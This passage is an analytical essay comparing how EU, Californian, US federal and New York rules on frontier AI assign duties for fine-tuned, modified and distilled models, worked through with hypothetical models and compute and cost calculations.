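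The guidelines do not specify who is responsible for a modification below the limit. Orrick reads them as implying that the original provider is. The Commission's reasoning gives this some support. Duties pass to the modifier because the original provider can't foresee the effects of a very large modification, so presumably it can be expected to foresee the effects of smaller ones. On this reading, M's developer would have to consider, before handing over C on 1 March, what a partner could do to it with a fine-tune of ordinary size.

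That is still different from testing P, which M's developer may never see. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so Orrick recommends getting the information by contract. The developer could require the partner to report each fine-tune, supply documentation and allow audits, and could restrict what the partner may change. It could also make the partner pay for any fines the partner's breaches cause.

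Such terms are harder to use with openly released models. The Act exempts open-source models without systemic risk from some documentation duties, but only if the licence lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on use in areas of significant risk. A developer that released S openly could probably forbid its use for weapons work, but it might lose the exemption if it required reports on every fine-tune.

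The partner may be responsible after all, because it sells P as its own product. The Act defines a provider partly by the name under which a model reaches the market, and Orrick suggests that a licensee who puts its own name on a modified model may become its provider. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg argue, by analogy with the Act's rule on rebranding high-risk systems, that a company takes on a provider's duties when it uses its own name to suggest a stake in a model's development. They think an invented product name would avoid this, which would make the duty very easy to escape.

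The Commission's wording leaves little room for this argument, since it makes a modifier a provider "only if" the modification causes a significant change. Companies seem to rely on this condition. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sold chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own brand and concluded that it was not a model provider. But that firm had changed only the prompts and the documents the chatbots could consult, whereas the partner changed C's weights.

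Most likely, M's developer has to anticipate the risks of fine-tunes like P, but nobody has to test P itself. The August results on M oblige its developer to reassess M and C, but the partner still has no duty to check whether P has the same capability. The Commission's power to demand a recall is directed at providers, so it is unclear whom it would order to withdraw P.

### Small modifications with large effects

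The main objection to the one-third rule is that a modification can greatly change a model's risks with very little compute. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain that a modifier can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, and can do either by accident. They cite a survey of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. If a technique had given P the equivalent of a fivefold increase on some benchmark, P would have performed there like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the partner would still have been far below the limit.

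Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If modifiers have no duties, nobody has to evaluate the modified model, because the original provider did not make it and a chatbot is not a high-risk system under the Act.

The Commission has a partial answer, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator and the actual test is whether the modification changes the model significantly. If fine-tuning had given P a serious new ability to help with biological weapons, the Commission could treat the partner as a provider even at 2% of C's compute. But the Commission gives companies little reason to expect this. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A partner that relied on the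 FAQ would have no reason to examine what P can do. Endal and colleagues describe two ways for companies to handle the uncertainty. A cautious company documents every modification as if it were a provider, while a more pragmatic one does so only for modifications that pass the compute threshold or clearly change the model's behaviour or risks.

The final guidelines also omit a safeguard that was in the AI Office's April 2025 draft. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They approved of this because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting development between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company never crossed the threshold, and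 the second is not a provider under the final indicator because it added only 22% of the original compute.

### Judging a model by its behaviour

An alternative to measuring compute is to compare the models themselves. Whether a modified model counts as new then depends on which properties matter. Sun and colleagues include the weights in their definition, so every fine-tune is a new model, even one that behaves exactly like the original. The external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre uses behaviour instead. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and they compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship once all its parts have been replaced.

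Their preferred method starts with a capability profile, a set of scores in four broad cognitive domains. Testers measure the profile before and after the modification and add up the absolute differences:

distance = |change in domain 1| + |change in domain 2| + |change in domain 3| + |change in domain 4|

If one fine-tune raises the first score from 5.0 to 5.5 and a later one raises the second from 4.0 to 4.3, the distances are 0.5 and 0.3, and the total distance from the original is 0.8. This measure was chosen because successive changes add up as long as they do not reverse one another. A regulator using this measure could always compare the latest version with the original, so it would not have Orrick's problem with repeated modifications.

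The second method compares answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, or chance-adjusted probability agreement, which corrects for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the full version, agreement depends on the probabilities that the models assign to each option, but a simpler version uses only their final answers. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were otherwise independent, both would be right 64% of the time, and both would give the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 95% of questions, CAPA is 0.86, which suggests that the models are closely similar. If they agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28.

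The two methods can give opposite results. A fine-tuned model may get different questions right while its overall scores stay the same, and then only CAPA registers a change. If the model instead answers exactly as before up to some level of difficulty but does much better on the next level, its capability profile can shift considerably even though most of its answers stay the same.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth, and because CAPA depends heavily on the choice of questions. This preference is a serious weakness for safety purposes. They acknowledge that a model improving only at a few specific tasks would not count as new. A fine-tune that made P much better at designing pathogens, and changed little else, would barely affect four broad scores. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a fuller profile could include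 a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do, but leave that for later work.

Testing every fine-tune would also be expensive, so they consider proxies that cost less to measure, such as the compute, money or data that went into the modification. They propose an experiment for each common technique: vary its strength systematically, apply it to several models, measure how much the capability profiles change, and set a limit on the proxy only if it predicts the change well. One design would round the weights of three older models to 8, 6 and 4 bits. They warn that the relationship between proxy and change will differ between techniques, and that removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one. The study is a research plan with no measured results or proposed limits, so it provides no evidence that a third of the original compute, or any other fraction, marks a significant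 change in behaviour.

### Compute plus a check for consequences

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third limit, but a modifier below it would do a consequence scan, a structured review of what could go wrong, based on the methods engineers use to find failures in products. If the scan revealed major risks from the modification, the modifier would also be a provider. Hacker and Holweg reject the strictest alternative, under which every fine-tune would count as substantial until tests showed otherwise, because many small companies could not carry out the tests.

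Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass such a scan, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. A significant change in any relevant risk would trigger the ordinary duties, but only a change in systemic risk would also trigger the safety duties. In P's case, customer-service conversations in the partner's data would probably raise no concern, but virology papers would.

A review of the training data is unlikely to predict emergent misalignment, in which training on a small dataset changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. This is a weakness in the proposal, which cites emergent misalignment as one reason to reject simple limits on the size of a fine-tune. The modifier would also do the scan itself, even though a finding of major risk would bring it more duties.

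Hacker and Holweg's wider plan, which they call federated compliance, addresses part of this by having both companies test. The original provider tests the base model with standard benchmarks, and the modifier tests the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. If the original provider also keeps a copy of the base model, comparing the two later can show which company's work caused a failure. The plan includes a database of models and their modifications and simpler procedures for small companies. For the family of M, joint testing would have meant that somebody tested P before its release in June, though a test designed for the partner's product might still have missed a capability that concerned nobody until August.

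They would also hold modifiers liable for harm. A company that substantially modifies a model would become its manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, so the same modification would create both the regulatory duties and the liability.

Hacker and Holweg place distillation at the far end of their range of modifications, beyond fine-tuning, and Endal and colleagues list it among the changes that Hacker and Holweg regard as substantial. The Commission's guidelines seem to lead to a different result for an outsider's student such as O. Distillation doesn't change M's weights, so O looks like the outsider's own new model, with its compute counted by the same rules as for S. Hacker and Holweg also think that a student of an above-threshold model should be presumed to have the teacher's capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary, which would put the burden of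 proof on O's developer, however much compute O used.

### Regulating the modifier or the original developer

A more basic question is which company should have the duty. Williams and colleagues compare three options: regulating modifiers directly, requiring original developers to guard against modifications, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation lets an authority act against the company that created the risk, but the number of companies makes this difficult. When Williams and colleagues wrote, Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and one Microsoft service that allows modifications had grown from about 1,000 customer organisations to 18,000 during 2023. They would ideally cover a modifier only if its changes were likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level and if regulating it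 as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. One possible criterion is whether the modified model still fits the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The partner could then release P without a full assessment of its own if P stayed within the safety case for C. The partner would need to see the safety case to check this, so the original developer would have to be required to share it.

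Duties on original developers keep the number of regulated companies small, but they work best when the developer keeps control of the weights. A developer can watch fine-tuning through its API and cut off a customer who trains on weapons data. It cannot do that with C, which runs on the partner's own machines. Williams and colleagues give the example of a cap on fine-tuning at 10% of the original compute, with extra checks above it, and P would also be below that cap. For a copy that leaves the company, it is more useful to vet the partner beforehand and leave a safety margin, so that C would remain acceptable even after a likely fine-tune. Williams and colleagues warn that developers under such a duty might forbid harmless modifications too.

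Liability law can address risks that regulations did not anticipate, but only after harm has occurred. Voluntary guidance may give companies too little reason to act. Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, writing modification risks into any rules for original developers, and preparing narrow duties for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

The Commission's approach is closest to the second option, with direct duties only for the very largest modifications. It defends the high limit mainly as a way to avoid regulatory burden. In its FAQ, the Commission says that the vast majority of developers should be able to build on existing models without excessive regulation, and it presents the guidelines as a source of legal certainty. In the guidelines, it acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach a third of the original compute. It calls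 the rule "primarily forward-looking", expects more modifiers to reach the limit as they use more compute, and may revise its approach.

This is a good defence for the thousands of companies that adapt a model to their own documents or customers, most of which could not assess systemic risk. It is less convincing for the partner, which used 2 × 10^24 FLOP on P, twenty times the level at which the Commission normally regards a newly trained language model as general-purpose. If the partner had used the same compute to train a weaker model from scratch, it would have had a provider's duties.

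## California's two definitions and the federal bill that borrows from them

Nobody in the EU has a clear duty to test a fine-tune like P. California came close to giving much of that duty to the original developer in August 2024, nearly a year before the Commission published its guidelines, when the state Legislature passed Senate Bill 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, partly because he thought a law based on size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and keeps the compute threshold but has no category for derivatives. Two federal proposals from 2026 reuse most of SB 53's definitions.

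### Derivatives in SB 1047

In the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a covered model was one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. (California also counts operations on whole numbers, which makes no difference to the examples here.) A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

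- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools or the removal of safeguards
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

A fine-tune of a covered model would have become a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Whoever made it would then have had their own duties as a developer. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

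California's fine-tuning threshold was 30% of its main threshold, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model like M, that was close to the Commission's limit of one third of the original model's training compute, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But California's threshold was a fixed amount, so the gap between the two would have widened as models grew. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the Commission's limit is 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times California's.

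A derivative had to be a copy of a covered model, so most of M's family would not have qualified. S and O contain none of M's weights. C is an earlier stage of M rather than a copy of it, and was too small to be a covered model itself. P, made from C, would not have qualified either. The category matters only if the partner fine-tunes M instead. The costs below assume a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

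| Compute for a fine-tune of M (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Status under SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | $2.8 million | Neither a derivative nor a new covered model, read literally |
| 1.5 × 10^25 | $21 million | Derivative of M |
| 4 × 10^25 | $56 million | New covered model, with the partner as its developer |

The result for the cheapest fine-tune looks like a drafting mistake. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes a June version with the same threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP but no $10 million test, so every fine-tune below the threshold was a derivative. The Legislature later added the cost test to both definitions. The test protects people who fine-tune cheaply when it is part of the definition of a new covered model, but in the definition of a derivative it relieves the original developer of responsibility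 for cheap fine-tunes, including those that strip out a model's safeguards. A court might have found a more sensible reading, and the developer's test plan still had to address the risks of post-training modifications, whatever they cost.

The original developer's duties extended to derivatives in two different ways:

| Duty of the original developer | Derivatives it applied to |
|---|---|
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Those the developer controls |
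| Be able to shut the model down promptly | Those the developer controls |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Those the developer controls |
| Test whether derivatives pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | All |
| Take reasonable care to keep derivatives from posing such a risk | All |
| Before release, take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | All |
| Make it possible to trace a derivative's actions back to it | All, as far as reasonably possible |

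"Critical harm" meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably severe harm. The developer also could not use or release a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The split follows what a developer can do. M's developer can't switch off a model on the partner's servers, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch. But M's developer can test, before releasing M, whether a fine-tune of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP could make the model dangerous. SB 1047 stated a duty to do this testing, which the Commission's guidelines only imply.

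The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. M's developer could still have required the partner to report each fine-tune, as Orrick recommends in Europe, but the contract could not have made the partner pay for the developer's own violations.

### SB 53's count, applied to C

SB 53 is a lighter law that mainly requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it imposes no general duty to take reasonable care. As of May 2026, it defined a frontier model as a foundation model (broadly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, an online legal library. That total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications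 that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least that much compute to train it. M's developer plans a run of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP, so it becomes a frontier developer when the run begins, well before it has a model above the threshold.

The developer is therefore already a frontier developer when it hands over C on 1 March. But C was trained with 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and is not itself a frontier model, so the developer owes no transparency report for the handover. If thieves later copied C from the partner's servers, that would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because the law defines model weights as numbers in a frontier model. In the EU, however, the same handover puts M itself on the market.

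SB 53 defines a frontier model in the past tense, as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 FLOP, and C was not. California's Attorney General, who enforces the law, could object that C is M at an earlier stage. The definition of a frontier developer refers to someone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, which suggests that the model exists from the start of the run. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the European rule that everything from one pre-training run is one model.

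This gives developers an obvious way to avoid duties. M's developer could give partners a checkpoint saved at 55 trillion tokens, just before the run crosses the threshold, and let them run a short decay phase themselves.

### The partner who crosses the threshold

P stays below the threshold. Suppose instead that the partner trains C on about 8.3 trillion more tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP:

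original run: 9.0 × 10^25

partner's training: 1.5 × 10^25

total: 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP

The resulting model appears to be a frontier model. C is the "preceding foundation model", the partner is the developer modifying it, and the count includes the original run regardless of who paid for it. If "the developer" instead meant whoever carried out the original run, the partner's compute would not count and the model would stay at 9.0 × 10^25. But that reading makes the word "preceding" hard to explain, since the word suggests that the modified model is a new one.

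The partner may still not be a frontier developer, because it has used only 15% of the required compute itself. A regulator could argue that the compute inherited from C counts toward the partner's total, as it does toward the model's. But then anyone who trained a frontier model would meet the compute test for developers, and the words about what the person "has used, or intends to use" would add nothing. Courts generally avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The law also instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates that keep the term "frontier developer" aimed at developers who are themselves at the frontier, which hardly describes a company that inherited 86% of its model's compute.

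This version is likely a frontier model with no frontier developer responsible for it. M's developer is a frontier developer, but it did not make or release this version. The partner did both and is probably exempt. The partner could even fine-tune M with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, five-sixths of M's own training compute, and remain exempt because it would have used less than 10^26. Under the Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a modifier of M becomes a provider at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

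There is still a good argument for the exemption. Without it, anyone who trained a small adapter for M and merged it into the weights would be a frontier developer, because their compute total would start at 1.08 × 10^26 operations. But the rule also exempts the few who use nearly enough compute to train a frontier model from scratch.

SB 53 doesn't specify whether compute used to generate training data counts toward the total, but S is far below the threshold either way. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 doesn't mention distillation.

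### Substantially modified versions

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

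SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It leaves large frontier developers to explain, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide when a change requires a new report. If M's developer gives M another round of reinforcement learning in September, the result is clearly a frontier model because training compute is counted cumulatively, but whether it needs a new report depends largely on the developer's own criterion. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the report, but they don't have to publish a criterion.

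One complaint about SB 53 is that it is unclear about modifications by third parties, and its wording supports this. The duty applies to a frontier developer that deploys a model. If a partner substantially modifies M and sells the result, the duty may apply to neither company, because the partner is probably not a frontier developer and M's developer is not deploying the modified version. A regulator could argue that M's developer should have assessed likely modifications before supplying M, but SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not expressly require testing for them.

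The definition of "deploy" is also hard to apply to fine-tuning. Giving a third party a frontier model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software" counts as deployment, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A partner that fine-tunes M could describe its work as modification or as development. Modification fits better if the partner intends to sell its own product, but the two could be hard to separate in a joint project.

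California may revise these definitions soon. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the law.

### Two federal texts, seven weeks apart

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft covered jobs, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies the frontier-model rules as the most important part for many AI companies. The draft would have blocked state laws in the area for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

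The FRONTIER Act is a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. The legislative tracker LegiScan lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (*US HB9925*, 2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. In early September the bill was still in committee.

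Both texts keep California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. (The copy of the July bill dated 22 July prints it as "10✖26", presumably a typo.) Small differences in wording in the rest of the compute clause change the answer for the partner that trained C to 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

In June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) counted the compute used in the original run of "such model" and in any later changes that its developer "applies to such model", but did not mention a preceding model. If the partner's version is a new model, its own training run took only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it is still C, its developer is the company that made C, and the partner's work does not count. Either way, the model probably stays below the threshold.

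The June draft also defined an AI model as a particular set of weights, so any further training would have produced a different model. That definition fits badly with a compute clause about changes a developer makes to the same model.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that definition and returns to California's "preceding foundation model", so the partner's version is a frontier model again. But it leaves out California's phrase about the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". Under the Act, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model using a quantity of compute that meets the technical specification.

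| Text | Is the 1.05 × 10^26 model a frontier model? | Is the partner a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably | Probably not |
| June draft | Probably not | No, unless the model counts and the partner's revenue exceeds $50 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably | Arguably |

If the partner is a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act, it must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The heavier duties, including a safety framework and an annual audit, apply only to companies that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

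The broad reading would cover hobbyists, which the sponsors may not have intended. The June draft exempted every developer with no more than $50 million in annual revenue, but the July bill has no such exemption for ordinary frontier developers. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a downloadable model of M's size would have "trained" a frontier model and would have to provide a transparency report when releasing it. To avoid this result, a court could read the compute requirement as referring to the entity's own compute, but that would bring back the Californian gap.

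### A modification that need not change the model

The two federal texts define "substantial modification" identically as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Their examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing model weights and adding a new feature. The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

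M's developer could therefore make a substantial modification without changing any of M's weights, for instance by letting customers fine-tune M through its API. A purely technical definition would miss this, even though opening a model to modification can raise the risk more than another round of training would. More troublingly, if the developer makes M much better at biology but offers it through the same interface to the same customers, the way it deploys M has arguably not changed. A report would then be due only if the improved version counted as a new model, and the bill has no test for that.

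The federal definition of "substantial modification" is also a problem in the compute clause, which counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification". California's version of the clause says "material modifications" and leaves the term undefined. Under the federal definition, the clause would count the compute used for a change in deployment, such as publishing the weights, even though such a change needs almost no compute. The sponsors probably meant technical changes to the model.

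The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set criteria, within 180 days of enactment, for deciding whether a change to a frontier model is a substantial modification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists these criteria among three sets of rules due by that deadline. The criteria could settle whether an improvement in a model's biology skills requires a new report, but the bill does not ask the Under Secretary to decide who is responsible when someone other than the model's developer makes the change.

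The Under Secretary could also raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold, a power to lower it would probably be more useful.

The FRONTIER Act counts unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, while California's SB 53 requires a resulting death or injury. If a partner fine-tuned M in breach of its licence and M's developer found out, the developer might have to report the incident under the FRONTIER Act within 72 hours.

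### Derivatives in the emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act's own rules on derivatives apply only to emergency orders. Through these orders, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also cover any model made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantisation, pruning (removing some of the weights) or merging. It would also cover models trained "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations, but only if they are made after the order is served.

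Suppose that the Secretary issues an order against M in August, after the tests:

| Model | Does the order automatically apply? |
|---|---|
| A 4-bit copy, fine-tune or merge of M | Yes |
| C | No, because M came from C's weights and not the other way round |
| P | No, because the partner made it from C |
| S | No, because its developer made it before the order |
| A later student of M | Yes, if M's outputs were a substantial part of its training |

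The omission of C is the most serious gap, since C contains most of the training that produced M and the partner could train it further. The Secretary may name additional models in an order, but only frontier models, and C is below the threshold. The Secretary could name the partner's 1.05 × 10^26 version if that version itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk. For students, the bill does not define "in substantial part". M supplied 1 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in S's training, less than 7%, but most of S's capability in a dangerous subject might come from those tokens.

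An order that applies to a model binds the named developer, its affiliates, and their successors and assigns. It binds anyone else only if they have actual notice of the order and act "in concert or participation" with one of them, so it may not bind every company that holds the model. If an independent partner had downloaded M in May and was selling its own fine-tune, the order would cover the fine-tune, but the partner could argue that it was acting alone. It would have good reason to, because penalties reach $10 million for each day of a violation and ten years in prison for a wilful one.

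The FRONTIER Act would also limit what states could do about these gaps. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in frontier-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it sets no three-year limit on this bar. Because the bar covers only "new" obligations, California could arguably keep enforcing SB 53's existing duties. A future California law requiring original developers to publish tests of likely fine-tunes would be much harder to defend.

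## New York's clause on distilled models

SB 53's definition of a frontier model leaves out a student like S, which has new weights and whose own training used little compute. New York's Legislature included a clause meant to cover such models in the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), which it passed in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement text in March 2026 that omits the clause and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

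### The clause as passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. The second was a model made "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

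The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique (one in which a model learns from example answers) that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition covers a smaller model trained on the larger model's text as well as one trained to match the larger model's probabilities.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and keep detailed test records. It could not deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

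Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor, said in TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025) that a company releasing a smaller version of a frontier model should have "the same responsibilities" as for the original. Otherwise a developer could keep the original in-house and sell only the smaller version, a loophole that Pistillo and Villalobos anticipated. They warn that the loophole is easier to use where authorities do not check compute reports or look for unreleased models.

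In The Cognitive Revolution's *The RAISE Act*, a podcast interview about an earlier draft, Bores also described the clause as "largely in response to DeepSeek", the Chinese company whose V3 model reportedly cost about $6 million to train. He did not expect the clause to cover V3, because he believed its teacher was an OpenAI model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. He wanted it to cover similar later models whose teachers were above the threshold.

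### What S costs

Suppose again that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A dollar then buys:

4 × 10^14 × 3,600 / 2 = 7.2 × 10^17 FLOP

At that price M costs $150 million, so it passes both tests for a teacher. The cost of S depends on what counts:

| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Cost | Over $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training S | 7.2 × 10^23 | $1.0 million | No |
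| Training S and generating the 1 trillion tokens kept | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.8 million | No |
| Training S and generating all 10 trillion tokens | 6.7 × 10^24 | $9.3 million | Yes |

Generating all 10 trillion tokens costs about $8.3 million, so S is covered only if that work is part of its cost.

The text supports the first row because it limits "compute cost" to compute used in "the final training run", valued at average published cloud prices in the United States. M generated its tokens before S's training began, so S costs $1 million and is not a frontier model. The other reading has some support, since Bores described the $5 million on the podcast as money spent in the process of distillation, which surely includes generating the data. But a statutory definition normally prevails over a sponsor's description of an earlier draft.

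The drafting history also favours the narrow reading. In an earlier print of the bill, the New York State Senate defined compute cost as the cost of compute "used in training a model", without mentioning a final run. That print also set no minimum cost for a distilled model, so S would have been a frontier model even with a compute cost of $1 million, as long as its capabilities were similar enough to M's.

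The $5 million minimum mostly helped companies like M's developer, which no longer had duties for models distilled from their own for less than that. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) defended the minimum with the example of a hedge fund that spends $100 million on specialised models and has an intern distil a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. But the earlier print would probably have exempted that fund anyway, because only spending on frontier models counted towards the $100 million that made a company a large developer.

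Because only the final run counts, the result also depends on timing. If M supplies next-token probabilities for all 15 trillion of S's training tokens while S trains, M's calculations are arguably part of the final run. They cost $12.5 million, which would take S well over the $5 million limit. If the developer computes and stores the same probabilities beforehand, the cost of S falls back to $1 million. Without counting the teacher's compute, a model with 8 billion parameters would need 75 trillion training tokens to reach $5 million, five times as many as S had.

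### Students outside the clause

Even at $9.3 million, S might not have qualified. It probably scores well below M on most benchmarks, so the developer could argue that its capabilities are not "similar or equivalent", and the Act had no test for deciding whether they are. A student model that matched M at designing pathogens but was much worse at everything else would arguably fall outside the definition.

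The clause clearly did not cover several other related models. The teacher had to qualify through its own training compute, so a student of C or S would not have counted. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher. If O were as large as M, the clause would not have covered it, however much it learned from M's outputs.

The clause would have applied to very few models at first. In June 2025, Mowshowitz thought only one existing model, xAI's Grok 3, was likely to be above 10^26. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many distillations had cost more than $5 million, and the answer was that there were probably none. Its forecast was that by 2029 about six companies would make such distillations, besides about six that trained frontier models themselves. The o3-pro figures are rough guesses, but the small number fits the sponsor's aim of regulating only the largest developers.

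The duties fell only on large developers, meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. M's developer qualified through M alone. An outsider could qualify through distilled models, and Bores gave the example of twenty costing $5 million each. If O cost $10 million and was the outsider's only frontier model, the outsider would have had no duties. This is a serious gap in a clause aimed at DeepSeek, since a company could copy one frontier model very well and stay far below $100 million.

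M's developer might still have had to consider O, because its safety protocol had to describe tests of whether M could be modified, or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This duty resembled the one in SB 1047 to test for dangerous derivatives, but it also covered some student models.

### How much compute a developer can save

The case for covering students depends partly on how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about tenfold, based on results of several kinds:

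- Orca, with 13 billion parameters, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's training compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, Google's early language model BERT, while DistilBERT is only 40% smaller.
- In kickstarting, a trained agent gives demonstrations to a new one. The new agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents in reinforcement learning, saved 10 to 15 times the compute when the goal was to match the old agent, but only 2 to 5 times when the goal was to surpass it.

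This evidence only weakly supports a tenfold compute saving for language models. The last two results come from reinforcement-learning agents, and the BERT figures measure model size, not training compute. Small models take little compute to train even without a teacher, so the saving from distillation is the difference in compute between a distilled model and an undistilled one with equal performance. Pistillo and Villalobos plot one such comparison for language models, in which the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings.

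If regulators lowered the American threshold in proportion to the saving, it would fall to 10^25 FLOP for a tenfold saving or 4 × 10^25 FLOP for a 2.5-fold saving. S would be below both, even counting all its generated tokens. New York's clause was closer to Pistillo and Villalobos' other proposal, a rule based on the teacher's compute, but it added a minimum cost.

At the prices above, $5 million buys 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so New York's minimum was stricter than a tenfold cut in the threshold. But the minimum was fixed in dollars, so it would rise to 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP if the price of compute halved. M would then cost $75 million and would no longer be a frontier model, so none of its students could be one either.

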